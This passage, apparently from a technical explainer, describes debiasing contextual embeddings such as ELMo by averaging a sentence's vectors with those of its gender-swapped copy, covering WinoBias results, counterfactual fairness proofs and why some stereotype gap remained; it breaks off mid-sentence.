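# Debiasing contextual embeddings by averaging gender-swapped sentences

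## What are contextual embeddings, and how does gender bias show in them?

Swap averaging is a way to reduce the gender stereotypes in the vectors that a language model computes from text. A program takes a sentence and replaces each word that reveals a person's gender, such as "she", "mother" or "Mr.", with its opposite-gender counterpart. It then runs both versions through the model and uses the average of the two vectors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this on a model named ELMo in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* and called it "neutralization". The method's main appeal is that it doesn't require retraining the model.

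### Static and contextual embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word or a longer piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so a program can search, sort or compare texts by arithmetic. The list has the same length however long the text is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write the vector as $e \in \mathbb{R}^d$, with one fixed $d$ for all texts. Other programs take the vector as input. For example, a tool that ranks job applications may use the vector of each CV instead of its words.

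Early word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe were static, meaning that each word had the same vector in every sentence. This works badly for a word with several meanings, such as "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe are words such as "game", "players" and "football", and hardly any relate to the theatre. A contextual embedding is a vector that the model computes for each occurrence of a word, using all the surrounding text. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) showed the difference with a new model, ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). For "play" in a sentence about baseball, the nearest match was a sentence praising another player's hitting and all-round play. For "play" in a sentence about Broadway, it was a sentence about actors and their roles.

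ELMo consists of two language models. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts each word from the words after it. Both are LSTMs, a kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time, and each has two layers. For the word at position $k$, ELMo joins the internal states of the two directions at each layer and adds up the layers with weights:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

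Here $h_{k,0}$ represents the word on its own, $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$ are the two context-dependent layers, the weights $s_j$ sum to one, and $\gamma$ scales the result. The system that uses the vectors learns $s_j$ and $\gamma$ for its own task, while the language models stay frozen. Because one of the two models runs from right to left, a pronoun near the end of a sentence can affect the vector of a job title near its start. In "the engineer went back to her home", the vector for "engineer" contains some information from "her".

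Transformers such as BERT, which have a different network design, soon replaced ELMo. Developers now also build embedding models on large language models like those behind chatbots.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much of the variation among a word's vectors in different contexts a single static vector could explain. In every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, it was under 5% on average. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which do not have several distinct meanings as "play" does. A word's neighbours can therefore change its vector even when the word is unambiguous, which is why "engineer" or "nurse" can pick up gender from a pronoun.

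A sentence can have a vector too. Most current methods compute it by taking the mean of the word vectors, according to *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025):

$$v(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s,i)$$

where $f(s,i)$ is the contextual vector of the $i$-th of the sentence's $n$ words. The distinction matters for gender. The word vector of "engineer" holds only what has leaked into it from "her". The sentence vector holds that leakage plus the vector of "her" itself.

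### Factual gender and stereotype

In most embeddings, the vectors for "mother" and "nurse" both lean to the female side of what researchers call a gender direction, along which male and female words differ. "Mother" has factual gender because it means a female parent, and removing gender from its vector would remove part of that meaning. The meaning of "nurse" doesn't include gender. In the US labour statistics that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, 90% of nurses were women, but the word applies equally well to the other 10%. Assuming that a nurse is female without further evidence is therefore stereotyping. A good debiasing method should correct the vector for "nurse" without changing the one for "mother".

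Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) make the same distinction in *Dual Debiasing* with two prompts: a model should give "he" a high probability after "The king laughed because", but favour no gender after "The salesperson laughed because". They also give reasons for not deleting gender everywhere. A chatbot has to keep using the pronouns a user has asked for, someone may ask who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and in languages such as German or Czech a translator constantly has to choose gendered forms.

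They put numbers on the two signals as well. Each test word had a factual score $x_f$ and a stereotype score $x_s$ from human annotators, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). With $y$ as the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after a prompt containing the word, they fitted

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0.$$

For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, $a_s$ was 0.234 and $a_f$ was 0.311, so the stereotype attached to a word affected the model's choice of pronoun about three quarters as much as the word's actual meaning did. The ratio was slightly worse in the newer Llama 3 8B, at 0.262 to 0.333.

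### Coreference resolution and the WinoBias test

Coreference resolution means deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. It has become a standard way to test for gender bias, because a system that cannot determine whom "she" refers to can fall back on a stereotype. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias, a test with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives a typical example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The paired sentence replaces "he" with "she".

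The physician is the one who was overwhelmed, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", because people hire help when they have too much work. In the labour statistics, 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries were women, so the "he" version fits the occupational stereotype and the "she" version contradicts it. A system that relies on the stereotype will correctly link "he" to the physician but wrongly link "she" to the secretary.

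Some WinoBias sentences, like this one, require knowledge of how the world works. Others also contain a grammatical cue. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot refer to the secretary, because English would then require "himself".

The stereotype gap is the difference between a system's scores on the two kinds of version:

$$\text{gap} = \text{score}_{\text{pro-stereotype}} - \text{score}_{\text{anti-stereotype}}$$

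The 2018 scores were F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. The average gap across three systems was 21.1 points. The one neural system, which used static GloVe vectors, scored 76.0 and 49.4 on sentences without a grammatical cue, a gap of 26.6. With the cue, it scored 88.7 and 75.2, and the gap fell by about half to 13.5, so the stereotype affected the system more when other evidence was hard to use.

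The gap means little without the average score, because a system that guessed at random would also have a gap of about zero. WinoBias also sorts occupations by simple majority, so "salesperson", at 48% women, counts as a male occupation even though few people would find a female salesperson surprising. Zhao and colleagues themselves note that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

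Researchers still use WinoBias. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) presented it to five open-weight chat models as a choice between two people and measured the gap in accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 29.2 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrank as the models got larger, from 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.5 at 14 billion and 6.7 at 32 billion. These figures don't show whether there has been progress since 2018, because the task was different then and none of these is a frontier model, but they do show that the problem is not limited to static embeddings.

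### Where gender sits in ELMo

Before they tried any remedy, Zhao and colleagues made three measurements of ELMo in 2019.

They first counted the pronouns in its training corpus and found about 5.3 million male and 1.6 million female ones. Near stereotypically male occupations, there were 170,000 male pronouns and 33,000 female ones. Male pronouns were also more common near stereotypically female occupations, by 81,000 to 36,000. These counts are rough because a pronoun near a job title may not refer to the worker, but they suggest that the corpus favours men in general and that stereotypes make the imbalance larger for some jobs than for others.

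To study the geometry of ELMo's vectors, the team drew 400 sentences with at least one gendered word from OntoNotes, a corpus with coreference annotations, and made a gender-swapped copy of each. They then subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave two main components, whereas GloVe has only one. One component separated male from female contexts, so "secretary" fell on different sides depending on whether the pronoun was "he" or "she". The other grouped the occupations themselves, with "lawyer" and "developer" at one end and "cashier" and "nurse" at the other. ELMo's vector for "nurse" therefore seems to contain gender information from both the sentence and the word itself. The evidence for the occupational component is weaker because it rests on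 a plot of selected words. Also, any part of a vector that stays the same in both versions cancels in the subtraction, so the analysis could only find directions in which the vectors change with the swap.

The last measurement used a classifier to predict a person's gender from only the ELMo vector of their occupation word. A pronoun or another gendered word elsewhere in the sentence determined the correct answer. The classifier was right for 95.1% of men and 80.6% of women. A vector is accurate when it reflects gender that the sentence specifies, as when an engineer goes back to "her" home. The bias lies in the difference between the two percentages. The test set was small, with 62 instances before the researchers added gender-swapped copies. The percentages fit 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62, which would make the difference nine sentences.

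### Gender in newer models

A Dutch experiment showed the same pattern as the ELMo classifier, but more strongly. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch, gave it short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), and checked whether the occupation's vector fell on the male or the female side of a gender direction. The side matched the stated gender in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype and in 43.7% of those that contradicted it. For women in stereotypically male jobs whose titles had no feminine ending, the match was only 9%, so the word "woman" made very little difference even three words before the job title. Part of this is due to Dutch grammar, since the unmarked job titles are historically masculine. The model had also seen only about 26 million words.

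Commercial embeddings also encode information about gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, embedded 1,112 applications to a master's programme with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Given the vectors for one random man and one random woman, a simple regression could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, which is unsurprising because the recommendation letters are full of pronouns. The researchers then altered the past admission scores, which run from 4 to 20, to favour men, and trained a model on the altered scores without giving it the applicants' gender as a separate field. When they raised men's scores by 2.5 points on average and lowered women's by as much, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to practically zero.

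Those vectors mostly reflected true facts about the applicants. Job advertisements show stereotype more clearly because they describe no particular person. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that in two recent embedding models, postings with assertive, "agentic" wording were closer to male words than postings with caring, "communal" wording were. The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, and statisticians usually call 0.8 large.

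ELMo's general tilt towards men, however, may no longer be typical. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers of unstated gender. By the last stage of training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were about three times those of the base model, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

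### Counterfactual fairness

Swap averaging aims at a particular idea of fairness: a prediction about a person should be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made this precise. Let $A$ be the protected attribute (here gender), $X$ everything else one observes about the person, $U$ the background factors one does not observe, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that $A$ could take,

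$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a].$$

Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction with $A$ set to $a'$, and the $x$ and $a$ after the bar are the person's actual features and group. Both sides condition on these facts, so the equation compares a person with their own counterfactual self, not with someone else. To compute the right-hand side, one infers the hidden factors $U$ from $x$ and $a$, changes $A$, and recomputes everything that depends on $A$. This requires a causal model of what depends on what, which Kusner and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

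Their example of a car insurer shows why leaving the attribute out is not enough. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and that members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour would overcharge that group without ever using race. Text embeddings likewise contain many features that correlate with attributes such as gender.

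A gender swap is a simpler substitute for the causal model. It changes only the gendered words, so it assumes that gender affects nothing else a person writes or has written about them. If that were true, a predictor that gives the same output for a text and its swapped copy would satisfy the definition. The assumption is harmless for a short WinoBias sentence but doubtful for a CV. The swapped copy of a man's CV would still list his ten years in the merchant navy, though he might never have gone to sea if he had been a woman.

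## How are the embeddings of a sentence and its gender-swapped copy averaged?

Swap averaging takes a text $x$ and an encoder $f$, which can be any model that turns text into vectors. It has five steps:

1. Find the gender-bearing words in $x$.
2. Write the swapped copy $s(x)$, which has the counterpart of each of those words and is otherwise the same.
3. Run the encoder on both versions separately.
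4. Match each word of $x$ with the word in the same place in $s(x)$.
5. Return the average of each matched pair of vectors:

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) + f(s(x))\big]$$

The swapped copy of "The nurse said she was tired" is "The nurse said he was tired". The new vector for "nurse" is the mean of its vectors in the two sentences. The new vector for "she" is the mean of the "she" vector from the original and the "he" vector from the copy.

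Zhao and colleagues trained their coreference system on ordinary ELMo vectors and averaged the embeddings only at test time, without changing the system itself. The drawback of not retraining is that the system gets inputs unlike any in its training data, such as a pronoun vector halfway between those for "he" and "she".

The arithmetic is simple. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps, because a program can miss gendered words or swap the wrong ones. The other steps also involve a few choices.

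### Word vectors, sentence vectors and layers

Sentence vectors don't need to be matched before averaging, because each version of the sentence has only one. *TransformerRanker* (2024), which describes a tool for choosing between language models, lists three common ways to get a sentence vector: take the mean of the word vectors, the vector of a special marker that some models place at the start of the text, or the vector of the last word. Swap averaging works with any of them.

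The result of averaging word vectors depends on the direction in which the encoder processes text. The models behind chatbots normally process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from left to right. In such a model, a token's vector cannot contain information about the tokens after it, as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) points out. In "The nurse said she was tired", "nurse" comes before the pronoun, so its vector is identical in both versions and averaging leaves it unchanged. In ELMo, only the half of the vector from the right-to-left model changes with the pronoun. In BERT, which uses the context on both sides at every layer, the whole vector can change.

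According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), many developers who turn chatbot-style models into embedding models remove this limit so that every token can draw on the whole text. *Causal2Vec* itself keeps the limit but gives the model an extra token containing a summary of the text from a small two-way encoder. In either design, the vector for "nurse" can pick up gender information from a later "she" for swap averaging to remove.

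Another choice is which layer's vectors to average. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, studied two multilingual models that have twelve layers on top of an initial embedding layer. In that initial layer, a vector depends only on the token and its position, so averaging there would change only the vectors of the swapped words. Most of their experiments used the sixth layer, which they chose by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's accuracy. This average would be about six even if all the layers did equally well, so it is weak evidence for preferring the middle. Their tasks concerned grammar and proper names, and they didn't measure stereotypes.

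ELMo adds up its layers with fixed weights, so averaging the two versions before or after that step gives the same result. The order does matter when an encoder scales its vectors to length one, because the mean of two different vectors of that length is shorter. The average then needs rescaling if a program requires vectors of length one.

### Matching tokens

A swapped word may split into a different number of tokens than the original. "Her" and "his" are single tokens in the most common type of tokenizer, but *Tokenization Matters* (2023) found that the neopronouns "xir" and "faer" split in two. First names cause this problem more often. White male names are the most common in training text, and *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) notes that they are also more likely to be a single token. In languages with gendered job titles, *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*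 (2023) found that female forms tend to split into more tokens than male forms. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the two forms sometimes differ only in their endings, as in "consejero" and "consejera".

Suppose a sentence starts with a man's name that is one token, and the woman's name that replaces it is two. Token 2 is then the word after the name in the original sentence and the second half of the name in the copy, and every later pair is also off by one. Matching tokens by number would therefore average the embeddings of unrelated words.

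The usual solution is to combine each word's tokens into one vector, then match the sentences word by word. Ács and colleagues tested nine ways to combine them, including taking the first token, the last token or the mean. Their two models split only 14.3% and 16.9% of English words, but 67.3% and 53.0% of Finnish words. The choice of method can affect how much gender information a word vector contains. When they predicted the grammatical gender of Czech adjectives from one model's vectors, accuracy was 41.5% with the first token and 77.1% with the last, probably because Czech adjectives mark gender in their endings. Keeping only the first token would therefore hide much of the grammatical gender before averaging.

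Matching by word still requires each gendered word to have a one-word counterpart. An extra token also shifts the tokens after it by one position, which can slightly change their vectors for reasons unrelated to gender.

The second pass doubles the encoder's computation, although the encoder can process the two versions in parallel. A text without gender-bearing words needs no second pass, because $s(x) = x$ and so $m(x) = f(x)$. The average takes up no more storage than an ordinary embedding, and a search index embeds each document once and keeps the vector, so the overhead there is modest.

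### Why the average is the same for both versions

The central property of swap averaging follows from one condition, which is that swapping twice restores the original text:

$$s(s(x)) = x$$

To find the averaged embedding of the swapped copy, put $s(x)$ in place of $x$ in the definition of $m$:

$$m(s(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s(x)) + f(s(s(x)))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s(x)) + f(x)\big] = m(x)$$

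Both versions have the same averaged embedding. A program whose only input is $m$ must therefore treat them identically, however complicated the program is.

The proof assumes only that the encoder always returns the same vector for the same text, so it holds even for an untrained network. Swap averaging doesn't require knowing how the encoder represents gender, whereas removing a gender direction from an embedding requires finding that direction first.

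Ordinary embeddings don't have this property. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard left-to-right transformer gives different prompts different last-token vectors, except at parameter values that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. When every prompt has its own vector, it is always possible in principle to tell from the last-token vector whether the text had "he" or "she". With $m$, even someone who reconstructed both sentences could not tell which was the original.

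Because of this property, a coreference system whose only input was $m$ would give the same answer to both sentences of a WinoBias pair, right or wrong, so its stereotype gap would be exactly zero. The 2019 system didn't meet this condition because it also received a static GloVe vector for each word, and the GloVe vectors of "he" and "she" differ.

Treating the two versions alike also does not guarantee that gender is unpredictable. Because most nurses are women, a classifier given the averaged embedding of a sentence about a nurse could guess "woman" every time and usually be right, without any information from the pronoun. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) defines an ideal form of erasure that would rule this out. It sends a vector and its counterfactual to the same point, as $m$ does, and it also requires the erased vectors of men's texts and women's texts to have the same overall distribution,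 so that no classifier could predict gender better with the vectors than without them. Averaging guarantees only the first property. Saillenfest's method changes the vectors rather than the text, because edits to text are hard to automate and often read badly.

### When the swap cannot be undone

English pronouns can break the condition $s(s(x)) = x$. Among the forms that Zhao and colleagues counted in ELMo's training corpus, three were male ("he", "his", "him") and only two were female ("she", "her"). "His keys" becomes "her keys" and "saw him" becomes "saw her", so "his" and "him" share a counterpart. A program that ignores grammar has to pick one of them whenever it finds "her". If it always picks "him", this happens:

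- $x$: "The nurse lost his keys."
- $s(x)$: "The nurse lost her keys."
- $s(s(x))$: "The nurse lost him keys."

The average for the first sentence combines "his" and "her", whereas the average for the second combines "her" and "him". In general, the error is

$$m(x) - m(s(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(s(s(x)))\big]$$

which is zero only if the encoder gives the original and the twice-swapped text the same vector. Here it is half the difference between a normal sentence and an ungrammatical one. A classifier could use that difference to work out which version it had received.

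Repeating the swap doesn't recover "his", because the program just alternates between "him" and "her". *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) states the requirement in terms of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Its word swaps form a group with two elements, the swap $g$ and the identity $e$, which does nothing. They satisfy $g \cdot g = e$, meaning that swapping twice restores the original sentence. A rule that sends two words to the same word cannot belong to such a group, because it can't be reversed.

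The remedy is to label each pronoun with its grammatical role before swapping, so that possessive "his" pairs with possessive "her", and "him" pairs with "her" as an object. This works as long as the program assigns the same labels in both versions. First names also have to be paired one to one, because if both "Anna" and "Mary" became "John", the swap could not be reversed.

The proof covers only the differences that the swap makes, so the average can still carry gender information if the program misses a gendered word. Suppose the program swaps pronouns correctly but has no entry for "mother". It turns "She is a mother" into "He is a mother" and back again, so the two versions have exactly the same average, but the word "mother" still reveals the person's gender in both. Even a program that never changes any word satisfies $s(s(x)) = x$, and $m$ is then just the ordinary embedding.

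### What averaging deletes and what it keeps

Any embedding can be written as the sum of two parts, $f(x) = c(x) + d(x)$, where

$$c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) + f(s(x))\big], \qquad d(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(s(x))\big]$$

If the swap is reversible, $c$ is the same for both versions and $d$ changes sign:

$$c(s(x)) = c(x), \qquad d(s(x)) = -d(x)$$

The shared part $c(x)$ equals $m(x)$, so averaging removes only $d$. A stereotype that affects the vector in the same way in both versions is part of $c$, so averaging leaves it intact.

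Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove a general form of this split. For a broad class of symmetries, including rotations, they divide a function into a part that the symmetry leaves unchanged and a part that averages to zero. They also show that averaging gives the closest possible function that ignores the symmetry. For a pair of sentences this is easy to check. If both versions must have the same vector $v$, the total squared distance that the two original vectors have to move is

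$$\|f(x) - v\|^2 + \|f(s(x)) - v\|^2$$

This is smallest when $v$ is the mean, where it equals $2\|d(x)\|^2$. The result weights both versions equally, just as the theorem assumes that a text and its transformed copy are equally likely. In real text they may not be. ELMo's training corpus, for example, has more male pronouns than female ones. A small change in distance can also greatly affect a particular task, so this result doesn't show how much the method reduces accuracy.

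An example with invented numbers shows what remains after averaging. Suppose the vector for "nurse" has only three coordinates. The first is the gender the word picks up from its context, the second is the gender the model associates with the occupation itself, and the third is everything else. Positive values in the first two coordinates mean female.

| Vector for "nurse" | Context gender | Occupational gender | Everything else |
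|---|---|---|---|
| In a sentence with "she" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| In a sentence with "he" | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The embeddings of the two sentences share the part (0.2, 0.5, 1.0). The rest is (0.6, 0, 0) in the "she" sentence and (−0.6, 0, 0) in the "he" sentence, so averaging removes it.

The context coordinate is now equal for the two nurses, but it isn't zero. In this example, "she" moves the vector further to the female side than "he" moves it to the male side, so the midpoint is slightly female. A program that classifies anyone with a positive first coordinate as a woman would have been right about both nurses before averaging. Now it would classify both as women, relying on the stereotype for each.

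The occupational coordinate hasn't changed. An engineer's vector might be (0.4, −0.5, 1.0) with "she" and (−0.8, −0.5, 1.0) with "he". The average is (−0.2, −0.5, 1.0), so engineers are still on the male side of both gender coordinates and nurses are still on the female side. A tool that ranks job applications could still favour occupations that the model associates with men. This would affect men and women in the same occupation equally, but it would hurt women more overall if more women than men were nurses.

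The example follows the contextual and occupational components that Zhao and colleagues found in ELMo, but real vectors are unlikely to separate so neatly. Each difference they analysed equals $2d(x)$, so the value along the occupational direction must have changed at least a little with the swap. Averaging would remove that change and keep the rest. If the occupational value were 0.6 with "she" and 0.4 with "he", the average would still be 0.5.

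### The theorem on counterfactual fairness

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, proved that averaging can satisfy Kusner and colleagues' full definition of counterfactual fairness. The method applies to any data if the equations of the causal model are known.

The method infers a person's hidden factors $u$ and computes their counterfactual features $\check{x}$ in the way that Kusner and colleagues describe. It then combines the real features $x$ and the counterfactual ones with a symmetric function $\sigma$, which is a function that gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs:

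$$R = \big[\sigma(x, \check{x}),\, u\big], \qquad \sigma(x, \check{x}) = \sigma(\check{x}, x)$$

The mean is one such function. According to the theorem, every predictor that uses only $R$ is counterfactually fair, whatever its parameters are. Developers can therefore train such a predictor for accuracy without adding a penalty for unfairness.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose that a student's grade is $b + wA + U$, where $A$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $U$ is the student's hidden ability, and $w$ is 0.2. A man with a grade of 3.4 would have had 3.2 as a woman, so his average is 3.3. A woman with the same $U$ has a real grade of 3.2 and a counterfactual grade of 3.4, so her average is also 3.3. Both averages equal $b + w/2 + U$, which does not contain $A$. The general proof uses the same idea. For a fixed $U$, changing a person's gender only swaps which member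 of the pair is real and which is counterfactual, and a symmetric function has the same output in either order.

Swap averaging fits this scheme because the function $\sigma(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}[f(x) + f(x')]$ is symmetric, even though it first runs each text through a neural network. If the swapped copy were the text that would have existed had the person been of the other gender, any predictor that uses only $m$ would be counterfactually fair.

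The method's results depend heavily on the assumption that the causal model is known. Zuo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known equations, and the average difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual prediction was exactly zero. For real data, they had to estimate the equations. On census records, with income as the target, averaging reduced the difference from 0.229 to 0.016 with one estimated causal model, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.3%. On law school records, the difference fell from 0.135 to 0.066 with one causal model but only from 0.134 to 0.108 with another. The remaining differences probably have the same cause as the "his keys" problem, because using an estimated model to convert a man to his female counterfactual and back may not exactly reproduce the original. The counterfactuals in these tests also came from the estimated models,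 so a small difference doesn't prove that the predictions would be fair under the true model.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For each possible answer, the method computes one score per gender and combines the scores with a mean, maximum or minimum, without retraining the underlying model. This averages the model's outputs instead of its embeddings. The proof explicitly assumes that, for each gender, the hidden factors can be recovered exactly from the features. Like $s(s(x)) = x$, this assumption ensures that the swap can be reversed. The computation grows in proportion to the number of groups.

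For text, where a gender swap is used in place of the causal model, Zuo and colleagues warn that replacing words may overlook causal relations between them. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) had already proposed a narrower goal, "counterfactual token fairness", which requires a model's output to stay the same when one identity word replaces another. A reversible swap and a predictor whose only input is $m$ are enough to meet this goal for the words on the list.

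In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) show what a known causal model for text would involve. They draw a graph of concepts, specify how each depends on the others, and have a language model write a document from the resulting values. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, such as gender, and update everything that depends on it. The language model then writes the document again with the same template and author persona. One of their datasets consists of CVs, and if gender affects a person's career in the graph, the counterfactual CV could list different jobs. They can do this because they wrote the rules that generated the documents, but nobody has those rules for a real CV.

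## Did averaging remove the bias when it was tested on ELMo?

Averaging removed only part of the bias. When Zhao and colleagues tested neutralization on a coreference system in 2019, the stereotype gap nearly vanished in sentences with a grammatical cue. In sentences that can be resolved only by meaning, 11.1 of the original 29.6 points remained. Most of the remaining gap probably came from inputs that had not been averaged.

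### The experiment

The team used the coreference system from *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* (Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, 2018), which was the most accurate when it appeared. They trained it on OntoNotes, with both static GloVe vectors and ELMo vectors as inputs, and tested it on WinoBias.

For neutralization, they left the trained coreference system unchanged and altered only the vectors it received. For comparison, they also tried swap augmentation, which meant adding gender-swapped copies of the OntoNotes documents to the training data and retraining the coreference system, but not ELMo.

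The table gives F1 scores on the development sets. The OntoNotes column shows how well each version did on ordinary text.

| Version | OntoNotes | Meaning only: pro | Meaning only: anti | Gap, meaning only | Gap, grammatical cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.7 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| Neutralization, first variant | 71.0 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Neutralization, second variant | 71.1 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
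| Swap augmentation, retrained | 71.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The gaps of 7.1 points or more were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the smaller ones were not. Neutralization didn't lower the average score on WinoBias. In the second variant, the system lost 7.4 points on the sentences that fit the stereotype but gained 11.1 on those that contradict it. Its average on the meaning-only sentences was 66.2, slightly above the retrained system's 65.4. On OntoNotes, all three remedies lowered the score by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

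In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that the bias on WinoBias "can be eliminated". This is true of data augmentation but not of averaging. In a differently worded abstract on a co-author's web page, the claim is only that data augmentation reduces the bias. Zhao was also more careful in a later talk, *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in NLP* (Zhao, 2020), saying that averaging removes "some of" the bias and augmentation "almost all".

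Even the augmentation result probably isn't due to augmentation alone. The 2019 table also has a row for an older system that used GloVe without ELMo, and its WinoBias scores after augmentation exactly match a row in the 2018 paper. For that row, Zhao and colleagues added the swapped copies, replaced people's names with placeholders, and used GloVe vectors from which they had removed a gender direction. With only the first two changes, the gap was still 5.9 points, compared with 1.1 with all three. The 2019 system with ELMo probably included all three changes too.

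It is also hard to tell how much ELMo contributed to the original gap. On the meaning-only sentences, the gap was 26.6 points in the older system and 3 points larger in the system with ELMo. Zhao and colleagues take this increase as a sign that ELMo passes its bias on. But the two systems also differ in their settings and design. Lee and colleagues attribute 3.2 points of their improvement on the OntoNotes test set to ELMo, 1.9 to different settings and 0.7 to two design changes. Any of these could have affected the gap. On sentences with a grammatical cue, the gap fell from 13.5 points in the older system to 7.1 in the system with ELMo.

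### What the two variants changed

The results table in the 2019 paper has two columns under "Neutralization", one for GloVe and one for ELMo. The marks appear to show that the first variant neutralized only the GloVe vectors and the second neutralized both. For GloVe, neutralization presumably means using the debiased vectors from 2018, since a static vector has no context to swap.

If that is right, the first variant wasn't swap averaging. Averaging the ELMo vectors would then have reduced the gap only from 14.3 to 11.1 points, and from 1.6 to 1.1 where grammar helps. The halving of the gap that is usually attributed to averaging would include the effect of debiasing GloVe.

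This reading could be wrong, because Zhao and colleagues describe only the averaging of ELMo vectors in their text and don't discuss the two rows separately. The OntoNotes scores also fit it poorly. The whole loss of 1.7 points came with the first variant, but one would expect averaging to do more damage, because it makes "he" and "she" look alike. If the first variant was ELMo averaging alone, then averaging did halve the gap. The second variant includes both changes on either reading, so 11.1 points is the figure to explain.

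### Where the remaining gap came from

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neutralization works only in simpler cases, where the system has other strong evidence to use. They say this agrees with Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's finding that removing all bias from an embedding is difficult.

The first part fits the numbers. A weakened gender signal can no longer outweigh a grammatical cue, but it may still determine the answer in a meaning-only sentence. This explains when leftover gender information matters, but not how any remained after averaging.

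The algebra of swap averaging narrows down the possible causes of the remaining gap, although the 2019 paper doesn't draw this inference. The system's prediction is $g(m(x), r(x))$, where $g$ is the trained system, $m(x)$ is the averaged ELMo embedding and $r(x)$ is every other input. The two sentences of a WinoBias pair are gender-swapped copies of each other, so an exact swap gives them the same $m$. If $r$ were also the same, the gap would be zero. The 11.1-point gap therefore means that either some other input differed between the two sentences or the swap was inexact.

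The averaged ELMo vector of "secretary" can still lean female. But to favor "she" over "he" for the secretary, the system also has to distinguish the two pronouns, and an exact average doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

### The inputs that were not averaged

The system could get the pronoun's gender from at least two sources other than ELMo. It builds on *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017), where each word's input combines static vectors with the output of a small network that processes the word's letters. The 2018 version added ELMo and used two sets of GloVe vectors. *A Benchmark of Rule-Based and Neural Coreference Resolution in Dutch Novels* (2020), which adapts the system to Dutch, also lists character features, GloVe and ELMo as inputs.

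"He" and "she" have different GloVe vectors and different spellings. The system's remaining features are the speaker, the genre, the distance between two expressions and their length in words, and replacing one pronoun with another doesn't change any of them.

These inputs mattered. When Lee and colleagues removed GloVe from the 2017 system, its F1 on OntoNotes fell by 2.4 points, and when they removed the character network instead, it fell by 0.9. The losses may be smaller in a system that also has ELMo.

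The design also gives static vectors a direct route to the final decision. For each expression $i$ that might refer to someone, such as "she" or "the secretary", the system builds a vector

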